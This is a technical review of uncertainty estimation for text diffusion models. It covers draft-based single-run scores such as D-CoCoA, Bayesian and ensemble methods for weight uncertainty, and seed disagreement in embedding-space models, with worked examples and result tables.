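Vazhentsev and colleagues tried to detect poor answers from one run with D-CoCoA, a score adapted from *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025), a method for autoregressive models. *CoCoA* multiplies a score based on token probabilities by the average dissimilarity between the answer and several sampled answers. The product is high only if the model gave the answer a low probability and the samples differ from it.

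Multiplying negative log probability by dissimilarity has a practical advantage over adding them. The negative log probability of a long text can reach dozens of nats, while dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so the sum would mostly reflect the probability. Changing the units of either factor doesn't change how the product ranks answers. On Mistral 7B, an autoregressive model, the mean PRR over seven datasets was 0.48 for the product and 0.43 for the sum. When Vashurin and colleagues used perplexity, which is smaller because it averages over tokens, the sum and the product tied at 0.46.

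D-CoCoA replaces the sampled answers with the drafts from one denoising run. It has a local and a global form:

local = commitment score × block dissimilarity

global = masking likelihood per token × number of steps × full dissimilarity

The local form compares drafts with the final text block by block. The global form estimates the likelihood from 16 random maskings of the finished answer and compares drafts of the whole text. DiffusionGemma has no mask symbol, so its global form uses the commitment score instead.

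In the Saint-Exupéry example, the commitment score was 0.16 and the dissimilarity 0.40, so the local score is their product, 0.064. If every draft had named Paris, the dissimilarity and the local score would both be 0, even if the model had committed "Paris" with a low probability. Multiplying the two can therefore hide uncertainty that one of them shows. In practice it seldom hides it completely, presumably because the RoBERTa network that compares the texts doesn't return a similarity of exactly 1. On MMLU, where LLaDA-1.5 needs only one step, the local score still had a PRR of 0.46, nearly the same as the 0.47 of the commitment score alone.

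The number of steps helps only the global form. On LLaDA-1.5, removing it lowered the global form's mean PRR from 0.33 to 0.28 and its PRR on GSM8K from 0.19 to −0.01. Adding it to the local form lowered the mean PRR from 0.35 to 0.34.

### Why drafts should be compared with the final text

A score could also compare the drafts with each other, as KLE does with the outputs of repeated runs, but it would not depend on which draft became the answer. Suppose two runs of ten drafts both end in Paris. The answer is Lyon in the first eight drafts of one run and in the first two of the other, and Paris in the rest. In each run, 16 of the 45 pairs of drafts disagree, so the pairwise score is 0.36 for both. Comparing each draft with the final text instead gives an average dissimilarity of 0.8 for the run that changed its answer late and 0.2 for the run that settled early.

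The same reasoning applies to repeated runs. If seven of ten samples name Canberra and three name Sydney, the pairwise score is the same whichever city the user sees, but the average dissimilarity from the displayed answer is 0.3 for Canberra and 0.7 for Sydney. Vashurin and colleagues tested both scores on autoregressive models. For answers generated at temperature 0, comparing the samples with the displayed answer rather than with each other raised the mean PRR by only about 0.01. The difference was larger on some tasks when the displayed answer was the most probable sample. On French translation with Mistral 7B, for example, the PRR rose from 0.54 to 0.71.

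Vazhentsev and colleagues applied several pairwise scores to the drafts from one run of a diffusion model. The table gives the mean PRR over their eight datasets and shows the best pairwise score for each model.

| Comparison | LLaDA-1.5 (masked) | Dream (masked) | ReFusion (masked) | DiffusionGemma (uniform-state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with each other, best score | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
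| Drafts with the final text | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Drafts with the final text, early-weighted | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

KLE, the strongest text-only score for repeated runs on these masked models, did badly on drafts, with a mean PRR of −0.06 on LLaDA-1.5. Comparing drafts with the final text worked clearly better than KLE on LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, but only slightly better on ReFusion. On DiffusionGemma, the pairwise score eccentricity beat the unweighted comparison with the final text, and a version of that comparison that gives early drafts more weight slightly beat both. Some of these differences may come from the similarity measure, since pairwise graph scores usually rely on an entailment model, while the score for dissimilarity between drafts and final text uses RoBERTa.

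### Accuracy and cost

Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained TraceDet and DynHD on the tasks they used for testing, which allows a fairer comparison than figures from separate studies would. The table again gives the mean PRR.

| Score | Runs needed | LLaDA-1.5 (masked) | Dream (masked) | ReFusion (masked) | DiffusionGemma (uniform-state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment probability | one | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
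| D-CoCoA, local | one | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| D-CoCoA, global | one | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| TraceDet (trained) | one | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| DynHD (trained) | one | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| KLE | several | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Best score from repeated runs | several | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The better form of D-CoCoA roughly matches KLE on LLaDA-1.5 and Dream and beats all the repeated-run scores on DiffusionGemma, but it falls well short on ReFusion. It matches or beats both trained detectors on every model without using labels. None of these scores is very accurate, though. Measured by AUROC instead of PRR, the global form averaged only 0.631 on DiffusionGemma, slightly below the commitment score's 0.635.

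Much of D-CoCoA's accuracy comes from token probabilities. Adding the dissimilarity to the commitment score, as the local form does, raises the mean PRR by 0.08 on Dream, but by only 0.02 on LLaDA-1.5 and 0.01 on ReFusion, and lowers it by 0.01 on DiffusionGemma. The choice of probability matters more than the dissimilarity. On LLaDA-1.5, replacing the commitment score in the local form with other likelihood estimates lowered the mean PRR from 0.35 to between 0.19 and 0.29.

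The main advantage of D-CoCoA is its cost. The commitment score needs no extra passes through the diffusion model, because the sampler has already computed the probabilities. The local form adds only a comparison by the much smaller RoBERTa network at each denoising step. It takes about a hundredth of the added runtime of KLE. The saving in arithmetic operations on LLaDA-1.5 is even larger, though the measurements cover only ten questions per dataset:

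| Added operations per question, in trillions | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| D-CoCoA, local | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| KLE | 95 | 1,870 |
| CoCoA with the masking likelihood | 153 | 2,112 |

These figures exclude the computation needed to generate the answer. A method that needs ten extra runs requires about eleven in total, instead of slightly more than one. Total computation therefore falls by a factor of about eleven, not a hundred. Vazhentsev and colleagues consider the saving especially important for diffusion models because speed is one of the main reasons to use them.

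Adding a few full samples can close most of the remaining gap in accuracy. Vazhentsev and colleagues built a hybrid score by multiplying the commitment score by the average of two dissimilarities, one between the final text and its drafts and one between the final text and M sampled answers. On LLaDA-1.5, one sample raised the mean PRR from 0.35 to 0.37. Two samples raised it to 0.38, the same as the best repeated-run score, and ten also gave 0.38 after rounding. Most of the benefit came from a few datasets, including GSM8K, where one sample raised the PRR from 0.23 to 0.31. The hybrid with two samples needs about three runs in total. It was tested only on LLaDA-1.5, so it is unclear whether two samples would also close the wider gap on ReFusion.

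### Doing without token probabilities

Both forms of D-CoCoA need token probabilities, but KLE needs only the finished texts. A fair comparison with KLE therefore uses single-run scores that also work without probabilities, such as the dissimilarity of the drafts or the remasking count. The table shows the best of these scores for each model, taken from the results of Vazhentsev and colleagues.

| Model | Best single-run score without probabilities | Its mean PRR | KLE | KLE's lead | KLE's lead without MMLU |
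|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 (masked) | early-weighted dissimilarity by block | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Dream (masked) | early-weighted dissimilarity by block | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| ReFusion (masked) | remasking count | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| DiffusionGemma (uniform-state) | remasking count | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

KLE leads on all four models, even though the comparison favors the single-run scores by using the best one for each model, chosen after the results were known. The last column leaves out MMLU, where the short runs of LLaDA-1.5 and ReFusion put trajectory scores at a disadvantage. Without MMLU, the gap shrinks on those two models, grows on Dream, and stays small on DiffusionGemma.

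Some results on GSM8K differ from the averages. The remasking count had a PRR of 0.56 on DiffusionGemma, compared with 0.18 for KLE, and the number of steps had a PRR of 0.29 on LLaDA-1.5, compared with 0.17 for KLE. On Dream and ReFusion, KLE did much better than these counts on the same problems. A single run can therefore give a better uncertainty estimate than several runs, even without probabilities, but which score works better depends on the model and the task.

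TRE, a score by Weng and colleagues, outperformed their repeated-run baselines on LLaDA and Dream. It needs the entropy of each token's distribution, so it supports the case for single runs only when probabilities are available. On 100 TriviaQA questions with LLaDA, it was the fastest of the methods they timed.

A user without access to probabilities could still combine the drafts of one run with the texts of two more. The hybrid score doesn't show how well this would work, because it includes the commitment score, which requires probabilities. Testing the hybrid score without that factor would show how many extra runs a text-only method needs to match KLE.

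## What do Bayesian methods and ensembles add?

Every score so far describes a model with one fixed set of weights. Training data are limited, so many other sets of weights would fit them about as well, and some of those would give different answers. Not knowing which set is right is called *weight uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty. A different noise seed changes a run's random draws but not the model's weights, so adding seeds can't show what answers other plausible weights would give.

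The law of total variance separates the two sources of variation. For an output Y and weights θ,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

The first term is the variance between seeds for fixed weights, averaged over the plausible weights. The second is the variance between the average outputs of different weights. Suppose the output is a single number and two sets of weights, A and B, are equally plausible:

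| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average | Variance between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Weights B | 8 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The variance within weights is 1. The averages, 3 and 9, are each 3 away from the overall mean of 6, so the variance between weights is 9. Together they add up to 10, the variance of all four numbers. Someone who runs only weights A sees a variance of 1, and more seeds would only make that estimate more precise.

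For answers in words, entropy can replace variance. Suppose weights A give Canberra in all five runs, while weights B give Sydney in four runs and Canberra in one. The ten pooled answers have an entropy of 0.67 nats, and the average entropy within each set of weights is 0.25. The difference, 0.42, is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. This calculation needs several runs for each set of weights, because with only one run each, the entropy within weights would always be 0 and all the variation between seeds would count as weight uncertainty.

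A method can also keep the seed fixed and change only the weights. In the table, this gives a variance of 9 for either seed, the same as the second term, but the two can differ. If weights A gave 2 and 4 for the two seeds and weights B gave 4 and 2, both averages would be 3 and the second term would be 0, yet changing the weights would still change the output for each seed. Fixing the seed measures whether this particular output depends on the weights, which is arguably what a user wants to know.

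### A variance for every pixel

Training a large model many times takes a lot of computation, so several methods train it once and estimate which nearby weights are also plausible. The Laplace approximation uses a Gaussian distribution centered on the trained weights, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the loss's curvature. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data constrain that weight tightly. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1. For large networks, researchers often apply the approximation only to the last layer.

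*BayesDiff* (Kou, Gan and colleagues, 2023) applied a last-layer Laplace approximation to image diffusion models. The networks in these models predict the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes part of it at each step. The last layer is usually linear in its weights, so a Gaussian over the weights gives a Gaussian over the predicted noise, with a variance for each pixel.

BayesDiff then carries this variance through the sampling steps. Suppose one step is xₜ₋₁ = a·xₜ − b·εₜ + s·z, where εₜ is the predicted noise, z is fresh random noise, and a, b and s are constants for that step. The variance of each pixel becomes

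Var(xₜ₋₁) = a² Var(xₜ) − 2ab Cov(xₜ, εₜ) + b² Var(εₜ) + s²

The calculation starts with a variance of 0 because the initial noise is known. The Laplace approximation supplies Var(εₜ). To estimate the covariance, BayesDiff draws ten versions of xₜ from a Gaussian with the current mean and variance and runs the network on each. For example, if a = 1, b = 0.5, Var(xₜ) = 0.40, Cov(xₜ, εₜ) = 0.10 and Var(εₜ) = 0.20, the new variance is 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35 when the sampler adds no noise. If it adds noise with s² = 0.30, the new variance is 0.65. After the last step, the variances form a map over the pixels, and their sum is a score for the image.

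Running ten extra network passes at every step would be slow, so Kou and colleagues computed the variance at only some steps. Generation with the uncertainty estimate then took at most twice as long as without it.

To test the score, they generated 60,000 images with models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and kept the 50,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They measured quality mainly with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of a set of generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. Dropping the most uncertain images instead of random ones lowered the FID from 7.24 to 6.81 for the U-ViT model at 256 × 256 pixels, and from 8.68 to 8.48 for the ADM model at 128 × 128.

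These gains are small, and nobody labeled individual images as good or bad. On inspection, the images with the highest uncertainty had cluttered backgrounds, while those with the lowest had a clear subject. A cluttered image may be harder to generate well, but it is not necessarily defective.

It is also unclear how much of the score reflects weight uncertainty. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Gupta, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that BayesDiff mixes weight uncertainty with the noise of the diffusion process. In the example above, fresh noise contributes 0.30 of the variance of 0.65, and would do so even if the weights were known exactly. This part of the objection doesn't apply to deterministic samplers, where s is 0, which Kou and colleagues used in their filtering tests. But they also found that small changes to the starting noise altered high-uncertainty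 faces more than low-uncertainty ones, so the score evidently tracks sensitivity to noise as well.

FLARE, a method from Gupta and colleagues, fixes all the random draws and adds up only the variance that comes from the weights. Each step adds b² J Σ Jᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the weights and J describes how the predicted noise changes with each weight. FLARE uses a random sample of weights from all layers, because using only the last layer would miss uncertainty that arises earlier in the network.

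FLARE was tested on small synthetic datasets of curves. Discarding the most uncertain samples made the remaining generated curves harder for a classifier to tell from real ones. On sine curves, the classifier's accuracy moved 93% of the way to chance with FLARE, 47% with a last-layer version and 13% with BayesDiff. On chirps, whose frequency changes over time, the figures were 74%, 59% and 42%. These results support the case against using only the last layer, but they are weak evidence about models with hundreds of millions of weights.

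### Disagreement about rare classes

An ensemble consists of several trained models, so it doesn't need a Gaussian approximation. *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks* (Berry, Brando and Meger, 2024) reduces the training computation by training only part of the network. Its method, DECU, starts with a pretrained image diffusion model that generates a picture for a given class, such as "bullfrog". It trains five versions of the layer that turns the class label into a vector and keeps the rest of the network frozen. Each version starts from different random weights and learns from a different selection of images. This leaves 512,000 parameters to train instead of 456 million and cuts the training time by 87%, though each version still took a week on one A100 graphics processor.

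To generate an image, DECU picks one of the five versions at random and lets it denoise up to a chosen branching point. All five then continue separately from the same state. The sampler is deterministic, so version i predicts a single next state μᵢ, and the uncertainty score compares these predictions in pairs:

I = −(1/5) Σᵢ ln[(1/5) Σⱼ exp(−‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²)]

If all five predictions are identical, every exponential is 1 and the score is 0. If they are far apart, only the comparison of each prediction with itself contributes, and the score reaches its maximum of ln 5 = 1.61. For an ensemble of two, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.38. Berry and colleagues measure the score immediately after the branching point, because the versions drift apart as they continue and the score approaches 1.61 regardless of the class.

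They designed the training data to know where the ensemble should be uncertain. Each version was trained on one image per class for 100 of the ImageNet classes, ten per class for another 100, and 100 per class for a third 100. For the remaining 700 classes, it was trained on all the images, about 1,300 per class. Average uncertainty fell as the number of training images rose. When the five versions generated complete images independently from the same noise, their average similarity on a standard scale was 0.36 for classes with one training image and 0.51 for classes with about 1,300.

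This tests weight uncertainty more directly than filtering images by quality does, because lack of data is the textbook cause of weight uncertainty. However, part of the disagreement comes from the experiment's setup, since each version usually saw a different image for a class with a single training image, while all versions saw the same images for the large classes. The versions also share a network of 456 million parameters, so their disagreement can't reflect uncertainty about those parameters. DECU estimates uncertainty about a class and doesn't try to identify individual bad images.

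### Comparing content instead of pixels

Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, used the same kind of last-layer Laplace approximation as BayesDiff in a simpler way. They generate an image with the trained weights, draw five other sets of weights from the approximation, and repeat the complete run with each set and the same noise. CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, turns each of the six images into a vector of features that describe its content. The score is the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to these vectors:

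u = ½ Σ_d ln[2πe (v_d + σ²)]

Here v_d is the variance of feature d across the images, and σ² is a small constant that keeps the entropy finite when all the images match.

A run uses the same set of weights throughout, but BayesDiff draws the predicted noise anew at every step, as if the weights kept changing. This can change the variance of the result. If wrong weights push a pixel by the same random amount, with a variance of 1, at each of four steps, the total push has a variance of 16, whereas four independent pushes would give a variance of only 4. BayesDiff's covariance term doesn't account for this correlation between steps, because it is computed from the network with its trained weights. FLARE also leaves out the correlation, although Gupta and colleagues found it numerically insignificant when they checked.

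Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 ImageNet images with each of two models and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. In the table, precision is the percentage of generated images that fall in the region of feature space that real images occupy, and recall is the percentage of real images that fall in the region that generated images occupy.

| Filter | ADM: FID | Precision | Recall | U-ViT: FID | Precision | Recall |
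|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.31 | 58.9 | 70.7 | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 |
| BayesDiff | 11.20 | 58.8 | 70.6 | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Realism score | 9.76 | 68.0 | 66.3 | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 |

Jazbec and colleagues' method lowered the FID about ten times as much as BayesDiff did on ADM and five times as much on U-ViT. The images with the highest scores had visible artifacts, and it was often hard to tell what they depicted. When Jazbec and colleagues measured the variation in pixels instead of CLIP features, the highest scores again went to images with cluttered backgrounds. Much of the improvement therefore comes from using CLIP features.

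The realism score measures how close an image lies to a set of real ones and doesn't use uncertainty. It had the highest precision on both models and a lower FID on ADM. Combining it with the uncertainty score gave a better FID than either alone, 9.54 on ADM and 7.60 on U-ViT, so weight uncertainty seems to add information that distance from real images lacks.

Five extra runs of 50 steps add 250 network passes to the original 50. A single extra run with 25 steps still gave an FID of 10.36 on ADM. That version takes much less compute, but its extra run uses larger steps than the original, so the weights are no longer the only thing that varies.

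### From pixels to tokens

BayesDiff's recursion has no direct counterpart in a masked diffusion model. A Laplace approximation could give a range of probabilities for a token at each masked position, such as 0.4 to 0.8 for "Canberra". But tokens are discrete, so once the sampler commits one, there is no numerical value whose variance could pass to the next step. With different weights, the sampler might have committed "Sydney", and the network would then have worked from a different text for the rest of the run.

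An embedding-space diffusion model updates vectors, so the recursion does carry over mathematically. In ELF's ODE sampler, a step of 0.1 from t = 0.5 gives z ← 0.8z + 0.2x̂, where x̂ is the clean prediction. For each coordinate, the variance becomes

0.64 Var(z) + 0.32 Cov(z, x̂) + 0.04 Var(x̂)

However, the same final variance can have different effects on the text. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the readout changes from "Canberra" to "Sydney" at a boundary. If the vector lies 0.1 from the boundary, the word changes with a probability of 16%. If it lies 0.5 away, the word almost never changes. Even when a word does change, the new one may be a synonym. A map of variance over token positions would therefore mix movement that doesn't change the word, changes in wording, and changes in the answer.

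The method of Jazbec and colleagues is easier to adapt because it only compares finished outputs, and they name text as a possible extension. One could generate a text with each set of weights from the same noise seed and replace CLIP with a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. But a sentence encoder may give similar vectors to "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney", so grouping the outputs by meaning, as semantic entropy does, would suit factual questions better.

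In masked models, varying the weights would have a practical advantage over varying the seed. Different weights can produce different answers even at temperature 0, so the comparison could use the same settings that produced the answer the user sees.

The compute required depends on how one gets the weights. A full ensemble of five LLaDA models would require five complete training runs. The Laplace approximation avoids the retraining, but each set of weights it supplies still needs a complete generation run, so using five sets takes about as much compute as five extra seeds. Model size doesn't rule out running the image methods on the embedding-space models LangFlow and ELF. LangFlow is smaller than the image models ADM (421 million parameters) and U-ViT (about 500 million), and the largest ELF is only somewhat larger.

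### Adapter ensembles in autoregressive models

For large language models, the usual compromise is an ensemble of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen network. The evidence on these ensembles is conflicting and comes from autoregressive models.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, trained five adapters with different random seeds for each of two models. Each adapter answered every question once, always choosing the most likely token, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of the five answers. For comparison, they took five random samples from one model and five answers to paraphrases of the question. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

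| What varies | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter weights | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Random sampling | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.383 |
| Wording of the question | 0.705 | 0.761 | 0.518 | 0.334 |

On TriviaQA, disagreement between adapters predicted errors no better than chance. The five adapters started from the same frozen network and learned from the same data, so they may have given the same answer too often for disagreement to reflect the network's uncertainty. On GSM8K, the adapters did as well as or better than the alternatives, but the correctness labels there are doubtful. Taparia and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference was at least 0.3, and a worked solution with a wrong final number can easily meet that threshold.

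Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) reported the opposite result in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They deliberately gave their five adapters different sizes, learning rates, target layers and resampled training data. They also kept each adapter's probability for every candidate answer, instead of just its preferred answer. For each candidate, the lowest and highest of the five probabilities form an interval, and the system answers only if one candidate's lowest probability exceeds every other candidate's highest.

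If the adapters give Canberra a probability between 0.55 and 0.80 and Sydney one between 0.10 and 0.35, the system answers "Canberra". If the intervals are 0.40 to 0.80 and 0.10 to 0.50, they overlap, so the system returns both cities. An average over the adapters would favor Canberra in both cases and hide this difference.

This rule gave a single answer for 73% to 91% of multiple-choice questions, with an accuracy of 89% to 98%. For open questions, Manchingal and colleagues compared the accuracy of different methods when each answered the same share of questions. Their method beat semantic entropy and Laplace-LoRA, a Laplace approximation over adapter weights, by up to 19 percentage points on CoQA and 9.5 on TriviaQA with supporting passages. Part of this lead could come from the ensemble's answers being more accurate, because accuracy at a fixed share depends on both the quality of the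 answers and how well the method ranks them.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show which choice matters most, but diversity among the adapters is a plausible candidate. In both studies, the adapters can only reveal uncertainty left by fine-tuning. If the frozen network learned a wrong date during pretraining, all five adapters may repeat it.

Part of the interval method would transfer easily to a masked model, because each adapter could supply the probabilities for a one-token answer in a single pass over one mask. Longer answers are harder because the method requires each adapter's probability for the complete answer, which text diffusion models don't directly provide.

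### What text diffusion research has tried

Searches found no Laplace, dropout or adapter-ensemble methods that estimate weight uncertainty in text diffusion models, whether masked or embedding-space. (Dropout switches off random units of a network in each run.) Two papers on masked models use related terms for something else.

*Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Bayesian Posterior* (Doyle, 2025) masks random parts of a finished text many times and averages the model's predictions for each hidden token. The "posterior" in the title is a distribution over tokens. Doyle subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction and calls the difference epistemic. This has the same form as the mutual information in the Canberra and Sydney example, but it is computed over different masks with the weights fixed. The model might predict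 "Canberra" with certainty when "Australia" is visible and with less certainty when "Australia" is hidden. The score would then be high because the context changed, even if the training data had determined every weight exactly. Doyle's theorem assumes a perfect denoiser, which would have no weight uncertainty.

In an experiment on Wikipedia text, Doyle sorted the tokens into ten groups by the entropy of the averaged prediction. The error rate rose with entropy across the groups, with a rank correlation of 0.996. However, averages over ten groups don't show how much the entropies of right and wrong tokens overlap, and an error here meant failing to restore a hidden word, which doesn't necessarily make a statement false. Applying the same formula to different weights instead of different masks would measure weight uncertainty, but would require one network pass per set of weights and mask.

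Asada and Miwa (2026), in *Principled Self-Correction in Discrete Diffusion*, use uncertainty to decide which tokens a masked model should mask again and rewrite. For each position i, they compute

scoreᵢ = Vᵢ + 1.5 √(ln n / (Nᵢ + 1))

where Vᵢ measures doubt from the token probabilities, n is the number of the current step, and Nᵢ counts how often the sampler has already masked that position again. At step 8, a confident token with V = 0.05 that the sampler has never remasked scores 2.21. A doubtful token with V = 0.60 that it has remasked three times scores only 1.68, so the confident token has priority. The second term makes sure that the sampler revisits confident tokens too, but it comes from a count and contains no information about the weights.

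Asada and Miwa combined this rule with training that teaches the model to correct its own drafts. On news summaries, the combination raised the faithfulness score given by a GPT-4.1 mini grader from 27.2 to 47.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The decoding rule alone reached 43.6, while the training alone scored 25.7, slightly below the baseline. Removing the rule's bonus for neglected tokens lowered the full system's score only to 45.8, so most of the rule's benefit came from the token probabilities. Asada and Miwa write that their training gives better-calibrated uncertainty, but they report no measure of calibration.

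One of their examples also shows why success with image artifacts may not carry over to factual errors. For a story about the original Kermit the Frog puppet being donated to a museum, the baseline wrote the garbled phrase "A original version of Kermit themit". The grader gave this summary 4 out of 5 for faithfulness and 2 for coherence. Another version fluently reported the donation of "a new version of Kermit the Frog" and received 2 for faithfulness and 3 for coherence. The garbled phrase resembles the image artifacts that filters were tested on, while the factual error in the fluent summary looks like normal text.

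Weight uncertainty could still help with facts that the training data barely cover, much as DECU's versions disagreed about classes with one training image. It would not help with a falsehood that the data repeat often, because every plausible set of weights would learn it. To test this in text, researchers could follow DECU's design and train several copies of a small embedding-space model on invented facts that appear once, ten times or a hundred times, then check whether the copies disagree more about the rare ones. Running a single copy the same number of times with different noise seeds would show whether changing the weights reveals errors that changing the seed does not.

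## Does seed disagreement carry over to models that denoise embeddings?

Seed disagreement can also be computed for models that denoise embeddings, because its definition doesn't depend on masks. As with LLaDA, you can run the model ten times, group the answers by meaning and compute their entropy. The evidence on whether this would find errors is indirect. Most of it comes from an older practice of running a model several times and comparing the outputs to choose the best one.

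### Keeping the candidate closest to the rest

Tasks such as translation call for a single good output. For these tasks, Li and colleagues generated a set S of candidates with Diffusion-LM and chose one by *minimum Bayes risk decoding*:

ŵ = argmin_{w ∈ S} (1/|S|) Σ_{w′ ∈ S} L(w, w′)

The loss L is large when two texts differ, so the formula selects the candidate that is closest to the others on average. Li and colleagues suggest negative BLEU as the loss. BLEU measures how many of one text's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in another text. Li and colleagues found that the method often returned good outputs, because a poor sample tends to differ from the rest. In *SeqDiffuSeq*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2022) applied the same rule to candidates that their embedding-space model generated from different noise seeds. The model paraphrases, simplifies and translates text.

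Suppose three seeds give the answers below. The answers are too short to contain runs of four words, so this version of BLEU counts only single words and pairs of adjacent words.

| Candidate | BLEU with the other two | Average | Risk (1 − average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra | 0.71 and 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| The capital is Sydney | 0.71 and 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| It is Canberra | 0.41 and 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

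The first candidate has the lowest risk and becomes the output. (The formula also compares each candidate with itself, but this doesn't change the ranking.)

### From choosing an answer to doubting it

The risk of the displayed answer can also serve as an uncertainty score, like the average dissimilarity in CoCoA. If BLEU is used to measure similarity, however, shared wording lowers the risk, much as it affects lexical similarity. In the table, "The capital is Sydney" has a lower risk than "It is Canberra" because it shares three words with the first candidate. Comparing the answers by meaning would give both Canberra answers a risk of 0.5 and the Sydney answer a risk of 1.

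Minimum Bayes risk decoding can choose good candidates without providing a good uncertainty score, even with a better measure of similarity. It compares candidates for one prompt, and works if the outliers tend to be worse. An uncertainty score has to compare different prompts, and a high risk may only mean that a sentence has many good paraphrases. Researchers could use existing outputs to test whether prompts with a higher risk get worse answers, but neither Li and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues report doing so.

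### Does Gaussian noise give more varied samples?

If an embedding-space model's samples vary more than a discrete model's, extra candidates should help it more. *A Reparameterized Discrete Diffusion Model for Text Generation* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compares DiffuSeq, an embedding-space model from 2022, with two versions of the paper's own discrete model, RDM. All three were trained to paraphrase Quora questions and to write questions about a given passage. The table shows BLEU scores against reference texts, from 0 to 100.

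| Model | Type | Paraphrases, 1 candidate | 10 candidates | Gain | Questions, 1 candidate | 10 candidates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuSeq | embedding-space | 18.45 | 23.71 | 5.26 | 14.05 | 15.69 | 1.64 |
| RDM-absorbing | masked | 23.36 | 25.10 | 1.74 | 16.99 | 17.91 | 0.92 |
| RDM-multinomial | uniform-state | 22.91 | 24.98 | 2.07 | 17.68 | 18.02 | 0.34 |

Using BLEU both to choose outputs and to grade them could inflate all these gains. But DiffuSeq's paraphrases also improved from 79.4 to 83.3 on BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's vectors. RDM-absorbing's score rose only from 83.7 to 84.7.

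Zheng and colleagues report that DiffuSeq benefits "slightly more" than RDM from extra candidates and suggest that Gaussian noise on the embeddings may make its samples more varied. They did not measure this variation, and there are other possible explanations. DiffuSeq's single outputs were worse, so they had more room to improve. RDM normally takes the most likely token, and its ten candidates were spread over three predicted lengths, so part of their variety came from length. Zheng and colleagues also note that a higher temperature would have made RDM's samples more diverse.

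SeqDiffuSeq also removes Gaussian noise from embeddings, but ten candidates improved its paraphrases by only 1.06 BLEU points, less than either version of RDM gained. In the same study, DiffuSeq gained more than 6 points. The difference in gain between these two embedding-space models is larger than that between SeqDiffuSeq and the discrete models, so the type of noise alone doesn't determine how much seeds disagree.

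### One set of weights, two samplers

In *DSL-LLaDA*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the masked model LLaDA-8B-Instruct for another 1,000 steps to accept noisy vectors, which made it possible to vary the sampler while keeping the weights fixed. Each step used 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 66 million tokens, a tiny fraction of LLaDA's original training data.

Their method gives each token a vector e of length 1 in 100 dimensions. During training, the noisy version is

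z = γe + √γ · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and γ is the signal-to-noise ratio. A softmax converts z into a weighted mixture of LLaDA's own input embeddings, including the one for the mask. At γ = 0 the result resembles a mask, and at high γ it resembles the true token. In between, it depends on the noise. For the word "Paris", the mixture's strongest token was "Paris" in 1 of 20 noise draws at γ = 10, 9 at γ = 25 and all 20 at γ = 50.

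Generation starts from random vectors of length 1. At each step, the network computes token probabilities, and the average embedding of the 512 most likely tokens becomes the clean prediction ê. The sampler moves the scaled vectors y = z/γ towards it:

y ← y + Δγ · (ê − y)/γ + (η/γ) · √Δγ · ξ

This is a simplified form, since the actual sampler averages two evaluations per step. Here ξ is fresh Gaussian noise and η sets its strength. No token becomes final before the readout.

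The adapted model can still fill in masks in the usual way. Yu and colleagues ran 20 prompts with five seeds and 64 network passes. Filling in masks at temperature 0 gave the same text for every seed. With the continuous sampler, the text differed between seeds, and perplexity varied from 5.98 to 6.99. A monitor measuring seed disagreement would therefore report complete certainty in the first case and some uncertainty in the second, although both samplers use the same weights.

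Yu and colleagues attribute the variation to the noise added at every step. They did not repeat the comparison with η = 0, where the random starting vectors could still produce different texts. They also did not check whether the texts gave different answers or only used different words.

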